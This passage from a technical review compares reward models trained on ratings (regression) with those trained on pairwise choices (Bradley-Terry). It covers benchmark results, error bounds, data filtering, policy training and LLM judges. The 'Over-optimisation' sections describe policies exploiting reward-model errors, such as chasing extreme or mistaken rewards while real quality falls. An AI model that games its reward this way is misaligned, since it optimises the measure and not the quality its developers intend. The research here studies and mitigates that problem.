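| Gemma-2B | 55.8 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 66.0 | 79.9 | 77.6 |
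| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3 | 56.8 | 77.7 |

Measured against the stronger baselines, joint training gains 0.8 points instead of 9.6 for Gemma and 2.3 instead of 13.9 for Mistral. Part of the difference probably comes from how the two teams combined the attributes. Zhang and colleagues took the plain average, which rewards a response for being long and complex as well as helpful. Ahrabian and colleagues searched for the weights that best separated chosen from rejected responses in a validation set, so their regression models also learned a little from choices.

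The Llama row is the closest to a matched test of the losses. Zhang and colleagues made the pairs from the HelpSteer2 ratings, so the joint model had no labels that the ratings-only model lacked. It scored 5.5 points higher, and the gain in a similar experiment with UltraFeedback was 6.3. But the ratings-only model scored 51.3, barely above guessing, while Ahrabian and colleagues reached 77.7 with the same starting model and ratings. The experiment therefore shows that adding a pairwise loss can partly make up for poor ratings-only training, but not that it would improve a model that was already trained well.

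When each method was used alone, Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry outperformed regression for both Gemma and Mistral in the smaller setting, while Ahrabian and colleagues found that regression did better for both. The pairwise datasets differ, which explains some of the disagreement. The starting models and benchmark were the same, so differences in data and training recipe were enough to change which method performed better.

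#### Effects on the policy

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the joint model was harder for a policy to exploit. They trained a Gemma-2B policy with their own reward models and scored its outputs with a seven-billion-parameter reward model, trained on a large set of preferences, as a stand-in for human judgement. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the stand-in's score rose slowly and then declined, while the reward used for training kept rising. With the joint model, both kept rising, even when they trained the policy using only the Bradley-Terry head.

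They also trained a rating model and a Bradley-Terry model separately and averaged their scores. In best-of-$n$ selection on prompts unlike the reward model's training data, this average did worse than the Bradley-Terry model alone because the rating model was too weak. A developer therefore can't count on getting the same benefit by averaging two separately trained reward models.

The advantage was less clear with a stronger reward model. With reward models built on Mistral-7B and unfamiliar prompts, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model showed no obvious decline either, though the joint model still did better. All of these comparisons use another reward model as the judge, so they can't reveal flaws that the judge shares.

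#### From squared error to pairwise error

To explain why the two losses work together, Zhang and colleagues use the same lemma that limits the error in a predicted gap. It also limits the error in the predicted preference probability. Let the predicted rewards of responses A and B differ from their true scores by $e_A$ and $e_B$. The predicted gap $\hat d$ then differs from the true gap $d$ by $e_A-e_B$. Because the slope of the sigmoid is never more than 1/4,

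$$\left|\sigma(\hat d)-\sigma(d)\right| \le \tfrac14\left|e_A-e_B\right|.$$

They conclude that the average error in the predicted preference probability is at most $\tfrac14\sqrt{2m}$, where $m$ is the mean squared error per response. For $m = 0.5$, this bound is 25 percentage points.

This constant holds only if the errors on the two responses don't tend to go in opposite directions. If the model scores A one point too high and B one point too low, $m$ is 1 and the gap is off by 2, but $\sqrt{2m}$ is only 1.41. Without the condition, the bound becomes $\tfrac12\sqrt m$, or 35 percentage points in the example.

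The lemma bounds the error in a probability, whereas best of $n$ depends on the order. A bound on misordering follows from the same reasoning. The model can reverse a pair only if the error in the gap is at least as large as the true gap. The average squared error in the gap is at most $4m$, so for pairs with a true gap of size $\Delta$, by Markov's inequality,

$$P(\text{wrong order}) \le \frac{4m}{\Delta^2}.$$

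With $m = 0.5$, at most 22 per cent of pairs with a true gap of 3 points can be in the wrong order. For a gap of 1 point, the bound is 200 per cent, which rules nothing out. A low squared error therefore limits how often a model misorders pairs with large gaps, but it guarantees little about the order of close pairs, which separate good reward models from mediocre ones.

The lemma also assumes that ratings and choices come from the same true score, in the same units. Zhang and colleagues treat each label as this score plus normally distributed noise, with no differences between raters, and they compute the probability of a choice by applying the sigmoid to the score gap. A gap of one rating point would then mean a 73 per cent preference on every prompt. The Linux example violates this assumption. A regression model that matched the mean ratings exactly would score program A 0.2 higher, implying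 that 55 per cent of people prefer it, when only 40 per cent do.

According to a further theorem, joint training makes both heads more accurate than training either one alone. The proof uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's weights. Adding ratings to choices adds information, which makes the estimates more precise. But this holds only if one set of weights is right for both tasks, and the proof applies in the limit of very large datasets, which is far from the case of 20,000 ratings and a network with billions of weights. Because the second dataset is extra evidence in the theorem, the same reasoning would imply a gain from adding labels of almost any related kind. To isolate the value of mixing formats, researchers would have to hold the annotation budget fixed and compare a mixture of ratings and choices with the same amount of either one.

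## Reward models in use: filtering data and training policies

Whether to train on ratings or pairwise choices also depends on what the reward model is for. In 2024, Wang and colleagues recommended regression for filtering training data. A predicted rating has a fixed meaning, so a developer can, for example, keep every response that scores above 3. With a Bradley-Terry model, they argued, a developer can only compare responses to the same prompt, for instance to keep the best of ten. For reinforcement learning, they recommended Bradley-Terry models as the most accurate, with regression a close second.

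Later experiments support the advice on filtering, although Bradley-Terry models filter better than the theory predicts. The evidence for the advice on reinforcement learning is much weaker.

### Selecting responses across prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested filtering directly. They scored a pool of responses to many prompts with a reward model, kept the top 30 per cent, and measured the quality of the selection by the average human rating of the kept responses. Their main pool was the HelpSteer validation set, which has 378 prompts with four responses each, so they kept 454 of 1,512 responses. On the 0-to-4 helpfulness scale, random selection gives an average of 2.83 and perfect selection gives 3.73.

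The reward models were versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs that annotators had both rated and compared. Regression and Bradley-Terry training each received 24 tuning trials, and the table shows averages over five random seeds.

| Training | Mean helpfulness of selected responses | Within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on ratings | 3.222 | 68.1% |
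| Regression, prompt means shuffled | 3.144 | 66.4% |
| Rating gap only, no prompt mean | 3.162 | 65.0% |
| Regression on choices (1 for chosen, 0 for rejected) | 3.054 | 62.9% |
| Bradley-Terry | 3.042 | 66.8% |
| Bradley-Terry with the rating gap as margin | 3.072 | 66.8% |

The regression-trained model selected responses rated 0.395 points higher than random selection did, and the Bradley-Terry model selected responses rated 0.215 points higher, a difference of 0.180 (95 per cent interval 0.124 to 0.244). The two models' within-prompt accuracies did not clearly differ. When each model picked the best of the four responses to every prompt, the ratings of their picks differed by only 0.016 points, well within the noise. A benchmark like RewardBench would therefore have given little reason to prefer either model.

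#### Where the advantage comes from

Shuffling the prompt means between prompts lowered selection quality by 0.078 points, and leaving them out lowered it by 0.060. Regression did better in every matched pair of seeds.

However, the prompt means explain only about a third of regression's lead over Bradley-Terry training. Training on rating gaps leaves each prompt's offset unconstrained, as Bradley-Terry training does, but the gap model still selected responses rated 0.120 points higher than those the Bradley-Terry model selected. The two methods' results did not overlap across the five seeds. Training settings may explain part of the difference, because the gap model used the settings tuned for regression. Bradley-Terry training may also overrate mediocre responses that annotators compared with terrible ones, since it keeps widening the gap between two scores after their order is right.

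Even with squared error, a reward model trained on pairwise choices selected responses about as poorly as one trained with Bradley-Terry. The chosen response is labeled 1 and the rejected one 0, so every pair has the same average and the model never learns that both responses to a prompt can be good.

Prompt means help even though HelpSteer2's ratings hardly differ between prompts. The mean rating of a pair of responses indicates whether those two are good, though it provides almost no information about other responses to the same prompt. If the two ratings are uncorrelated, half of the total variance in ratings lies between the pairs' means. A model trained only on the gap between the two ratings gets no direct information from that half.

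The test favours regression in one respect, because it measures quality with the same kind of rating that the regression model learned to predict. The researchers also lost the weights of the shuffled and gap-only models after scoring. With retrained versions, the three models ranked in the same order, and regression led by 0.103 and 0.042 points.

### Better within prompts, worse across them

The mean rating of only two responses is a rough guide to how well models handle a prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore repeated the experiment on the first HelpSteer, training on all four responses to each of 5,239 prompts and testing on 1,123 others. This time random selection gave 2.85 and perfect selection 3.81.

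| Model size and prompt means | Mean helpfulness of selected responses | Within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion, shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion, omitted | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion, correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion, shuffled | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion, omitted | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At both sizes, the model without prompt means ranked responses to the same prompt most accurately but selected worse responses than the model with correct means. A developer who chose a filter by its within-prompt accuracy would therefore have picked a worse one. The loss of 0.118 points at the larger size is modest, equivalent to about one selected response in eight being a full point worse.

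All versions used settings tuned for ordinary regression, which may have helped the model with correct means. Some of that model's gain could also come from learning which topics had strict raters, since the test ratings came from the same annotation project. The experiment did not include a Bradley-Terry model, so it shows the value of the prompt means but not the full difference between the two methods.

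### Prompt offsets in released models

The Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain the prompt offset, so the offsets of released pairwise models might be useless or harmful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with six public models of seven or eight billion parameters. They had two small language models write twelve reference responses to each prompt, then subtracted the references' average score from the score of every response in the pool. This removes most of the offset without changing the order of responses within each prompt.

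| Reward model | Trained on | Selection by original scores | Selection after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | choices | 3.27 | 2.94 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | choices | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | choices | 3.20 | 3.06 |
| URM-8B | ratings | 3.28 | 3.13 |
| ArmoRM-8B | ratings | 3.33 | 3.20 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 3.31 | 3.25 |

Subtraction made every selection worse, and the average loss was about twice as large for the pairwise models as for the models trained on ratings. For the Skywork-V2 model, subtraction replaced half of the selected responses. The new responses had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced, so the overall average fell by half the difference, or 0.33 points.

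The pairwise models had therefore learned offsets that carry information about quality, even though their loss did not require it. Much of this information comes from the prompt. With the original prompts, the six models' average scores for each prompt had correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 with the average human ratings. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

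All three models trained on ratings selected better responses than the three pairwise models, but their average lead was 0.07 points, much less than in the matched experiment. The comparison is also unfair, because ArmoRM and DPA were trained on the first HelpSteer. URM, which was not, beat Skywork-V2 by less than 0.01 points.

A useful offset can still be far from accurate. The researchers calculated that each model's selection would improve by 0.36 to 0.48 points if it took the ideal number of responses from each prompt but kept its own ranking within prompts. Also correcting those rankings would add only 0.04 to 0.06 points. These figures overstate the possible improvement because they treat each annotator's rating as the truth, but they suggest that most of the remaining error comes from taking too many responses from some prompts and too few from others.

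Prompt length is one source of this error. On HelpSteer2, 15 of 17 released models gave clearly lower average scores to responses to longer prompts, while human ratings showed no clear difference. A filter based on these scores would probably discard too many responses to long prompts.

### Using one threshold on new data

Keeping the top 30 per cent of a pool needs only a ranking. A fixed threshold, which Wang and colleagues gave as a reason to use regression, also requires the scores to mean the same thing on new data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set each model's threshold so that 30 per cent of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts passed, then applied it elsewhere. On the other half, 26 to 35 per cent passed. On HelpSteer2, the results were very different:

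| Reward model | Trained on | Share of HelpSteer2 responses that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | choices | 46–49% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | choices | 32–33% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | choices | 49–50% |
| URM-8B | ratings | 58–60% |
| ArmoRM-8B | ratings | 54–57% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 54–57% |

A developer who expected to keep 30 per cent would have kept nearly twice as much with any of the models trained on ratings. The threshold may still have worked as intended, because HelpSteer2's ratings are more spread out than HelpSteer's. More of its responses are therefore very good, and a threshold that represents a fixed quality should keep more of them.

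The responses that passed the threshold had similar average ratings on both datasets, roughly 3.2 to 3.4. But the threshold was worse at keeping out bad responses on HelpSteer2, where 3.4 to 8.5 per cent of the responses that passed had a rating below 2, compared with 0.4 to 3.1 per cent on HelpSteer. DPA, a model trained on ratings, had the highest percentage on HelpSteer2.

These results don't indicate that training on ratings makes thresholds transfer better, but they come from only six models trained on different data, so they aren't conclusive. Developers of either kind of model would benefit from having people rate a sample from the new pool before reusing a threshold.

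### Does a better selection give a better policy?

Developers filter data to train better language models, so a higher average rating is only an intermediate goal. In a preliminary test using direct preference optimisation, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected training data once by a reward model's original scores and once by its scores after subtracting each prompt's average. The two selections shared just under half their contents, but the resulting policies performed about equally well.

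The test was too weak to show that selection doesn't matter. Both policies won only 50 to 51 per cent of comparisons with the model they started from, so training had barely improved either of them. The language model judges were also unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, one judge gave consistent verdicts on only about a quarter of the prompts, and the other on about a tenth. The experiment also used two versions of the same scores, so it did not directly compare regression with Bradley-Terry training.

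### Policies trained with each reward model

The advice to use Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning was based on their accuracy. But the most accurate one had also been trained on ratings, and among models trained with only one method, regression models were slightly more accurate.

Wang and colleagues used the combined model to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and with REINFORCE using the leave-one-out baseline. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and uses its predictions as the baseline. They also ran PPO with an older regression model. The table gives the resulting scores and the average answer length in characters.

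| Policy | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| PPO, older regression model | 38.2 | 49.3 | 1,506 |
| PPO, combined model | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE, combined model | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

With PPO, the policy trained with the combined model scored 5.6 points higher on AlpacaEval and 9.3 points higher on Arena Hard than the policy trained with the older regression model. The difference in loss function is only one of several possible causes. The regression model also started from an older model, scored lower on RewardBench and was not trained on choices. The combined model's policy also benefited from a second round of PPO, while the regression model's policy did not.

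Changing the algorithm made a larger difference than changing the reward model. With the same combined model, REINFORCE scored 13.8 points higher than PPO on AlpacaEval and 26.4 points higher on Arena Hard. GPT-4 judges both benchmarks, and some of the Arena Hard gain may be due to it preferring long answers, but AlpacaEval corrects for length. REINFORCE also sampled four times as many responses per training step.

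Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO's learned baseline introduced bias and instability. The per-prompt offsets in a Bradley-Terry model's rewards may make this worse, because PPO's baseline has to learn them, while REINFORCE's leave-one-out baseline removes them exactly. If so, regression rewards should narrow the gap between PPO and REINFORCE. Running REINFORCE with the regression model would have tested this and shown whether the combined model keeps its advantage.

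### Over-optimisation

A policy over-optimises a reward model when its reward keeps rising but the real quality of its responses falls. This plausibly happens sooner with Bradley-Terry rewards, because a Bradley-Terry model can give extreme rewards that a policy learns to seek. Regression trains the difference between two responses' scores to match the difference in their ratings, and it usually keeps scores within the range of the ratings. But regression often gives good responses similar scores, and a policy can also exploit errors in those small differences.

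#### Experiments with combined losses

The policy experiments by Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing this. Joint training on ratings and choices delayed or prevented over-optimisation in their smaller models. They also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 405 responses from Gemma-2B to familiar prompts. As the number of responses grew, scores from the stand-in for human judgement fell for the Bradley-Terry model's picks and rose for the joint model's.

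Averaging the scores of separately trained rating and Bradley-Terry models hurt best-of-$n$ selection on unfamiliar prompts, but it worked better in PPO, where the policy's true reward rose steadily. Ratings may therefore make a reward model harder to exploit even when they make it less accurate. But the main experiments include no policy trained with a ratings-only reward model, so they don't test whether pure regression would resist exploitation longer than pure Bradley-Terry training.

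#### Extreme rewards

*SoliReward* (2025), a paper on video generation, gives some evidence that extreme rewards are harmful. It compares plain Bradley-Terry training with a version that also learns from ties. The two reward models had comparable accuracy, but the policy trained with the ties version produced better videos. The paper attributes the difference to outlier videos whose abnormally high rewards dominated the policy updates.

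In GRPO, which standardises the rewards within each group, an outlier can change the sign of another response's score. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the top reward is 20 instead of 4, they become −0.70, −0.57, −0.45 and 1.72. The response in second place now has a negative score, so training makes it less probable, although its own reward hasn't changed. If the 20 is a mistake, the policy learns mainly from that incorrect reward.

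Regression might offer similar protection, since it trains the model to give equal rewards to equally rated responses. But *SoliReward* supports learning from ties, which developers can also do with pairwise data.

#### A limit set by the data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a policy can usefully move from its starting point given the amount of preference data. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is at most $K$ and the data contain $M$ comparisons, the average true reward can rise by at most

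$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that any given response is a candidate answer to the new prompt.

The $K$ term limits how strongly the policy can favour good responses. The $M$ term applies because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the policy can do no better than choose the best of those that suit the prompt. The limit set by the data rises slowly, from 3.7 to only 4.3 standard deviations when $2pM$ rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further drift brings no guaranteed gain and gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

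The proof of this upper limit depends on how many responses appear in the data, not on whether the labels are choices, so the same limit would hold for $2M$ rated responses. A real policy could still get closer to the limit with one kind of label than with the other, because ratings and choices have different amounts of noise. A real network also learns from similarities between responses, which the independence assumption leaves out.

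Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true rewards and training smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its choices. With fitted constants, the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. The smaller models all learned from comparisons, so the experiment confirms the slow improvement from more data only for that format.

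### What developers use now

Some released reward models are still trained on ratings and others on pairwise choices. Among the models listed by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, ten learned from choices, three from ratings and two from both. Seven of the ten pairwise models belong to one family, Skywork-Reward-V2, with sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so these counts don't show how common each method is across the field.

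The two models trained on both ratings and preferences come from NVIDIA. One is Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, from HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues used both kinds of label because they consider them complementary.

#### Judges that write their verdict

Many developers now use a language model as a judge, which writes its verdict as text. A judge can compare two responses or score one at a time. Wang and colleagues trained judges to explain which of two responses was better, but none scored above 90.0 on RewardBench. An explanation can also take hundreds of generated tokens, while a conventional reward model needs about as much computation as generating a single token. Wang and colleagues recommended these judges mainly for helping people evaluate responses, because the explanations are useful to them.

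Scoring responses separately also takes less computation than comparing them in pairs. A judge needs 120 comparisons to cover every pair among 16 responses, but only 16 scores to rate each one separately. *IRPM* (2026) gives the computation required by pairwise judges during reinforcement learning as its main motivation. Its method samples several assessments of the chosen response and several of the rejected one, then trains the judge by comparing the two groups. The trained judge scores single responses, although its training data are pairwise preferences.

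*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) also trains a judge to recover human preferences while scoring one response at a time, in this case against a rubric. The scores serve as rewards in GRPO. For direct preference optimisation, the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each instruction become the chosen and rejected responses.

Developers can thus collect choices and still get a judge that outputs something like a rating. The scores aren't necessarily comparable across prompts, though. If training only compares responses to the same prompt, it leaves each prompt's offset undetermined, as in a Bradley-Terry model.

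*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training Beam, a language model, with GRPO and a judge that compared each response with a fixed anchor response to the same prompt. The judge chose one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, which the developers converted to rewards between 0 and 1. This method needs only one comparison per response.

They had found problems with both alternatives. Scoring responses separately put the rewards for a prompt within about a quarter of the available range, while log-odds from pairwise judgements gave nearly the maximum reward for slight or non-existent differences in quality. One would expect the first problem from crowded rating scales and the second from Bradley-Terry margins when a judge is very consistent.

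GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would normally cancel out a uniform compression of their range. But Beam's developers also subtracted a penalty for long answers from the reward. If quality differences cover only a quarter of the range, the same penalty is four times as large relative to them. Using five levels limits both problems but ignores differences within a level.

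Ratings from strong judges have a similar weakness. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to rate each HelpSteer response ten times, then averaged the ratings. Among pairs of responses to the same prompt, 36 per cent were still tied for Sonnet and 27 per cent for Haiku. On the untied pairs, both models agreed with the human ratings about three-quarters of the time. The responses they selected across prompts had average ratings of 3.23 and 3.26, no better than those selected by the eight-billion-parameter reward models, which score each response in a single pass.
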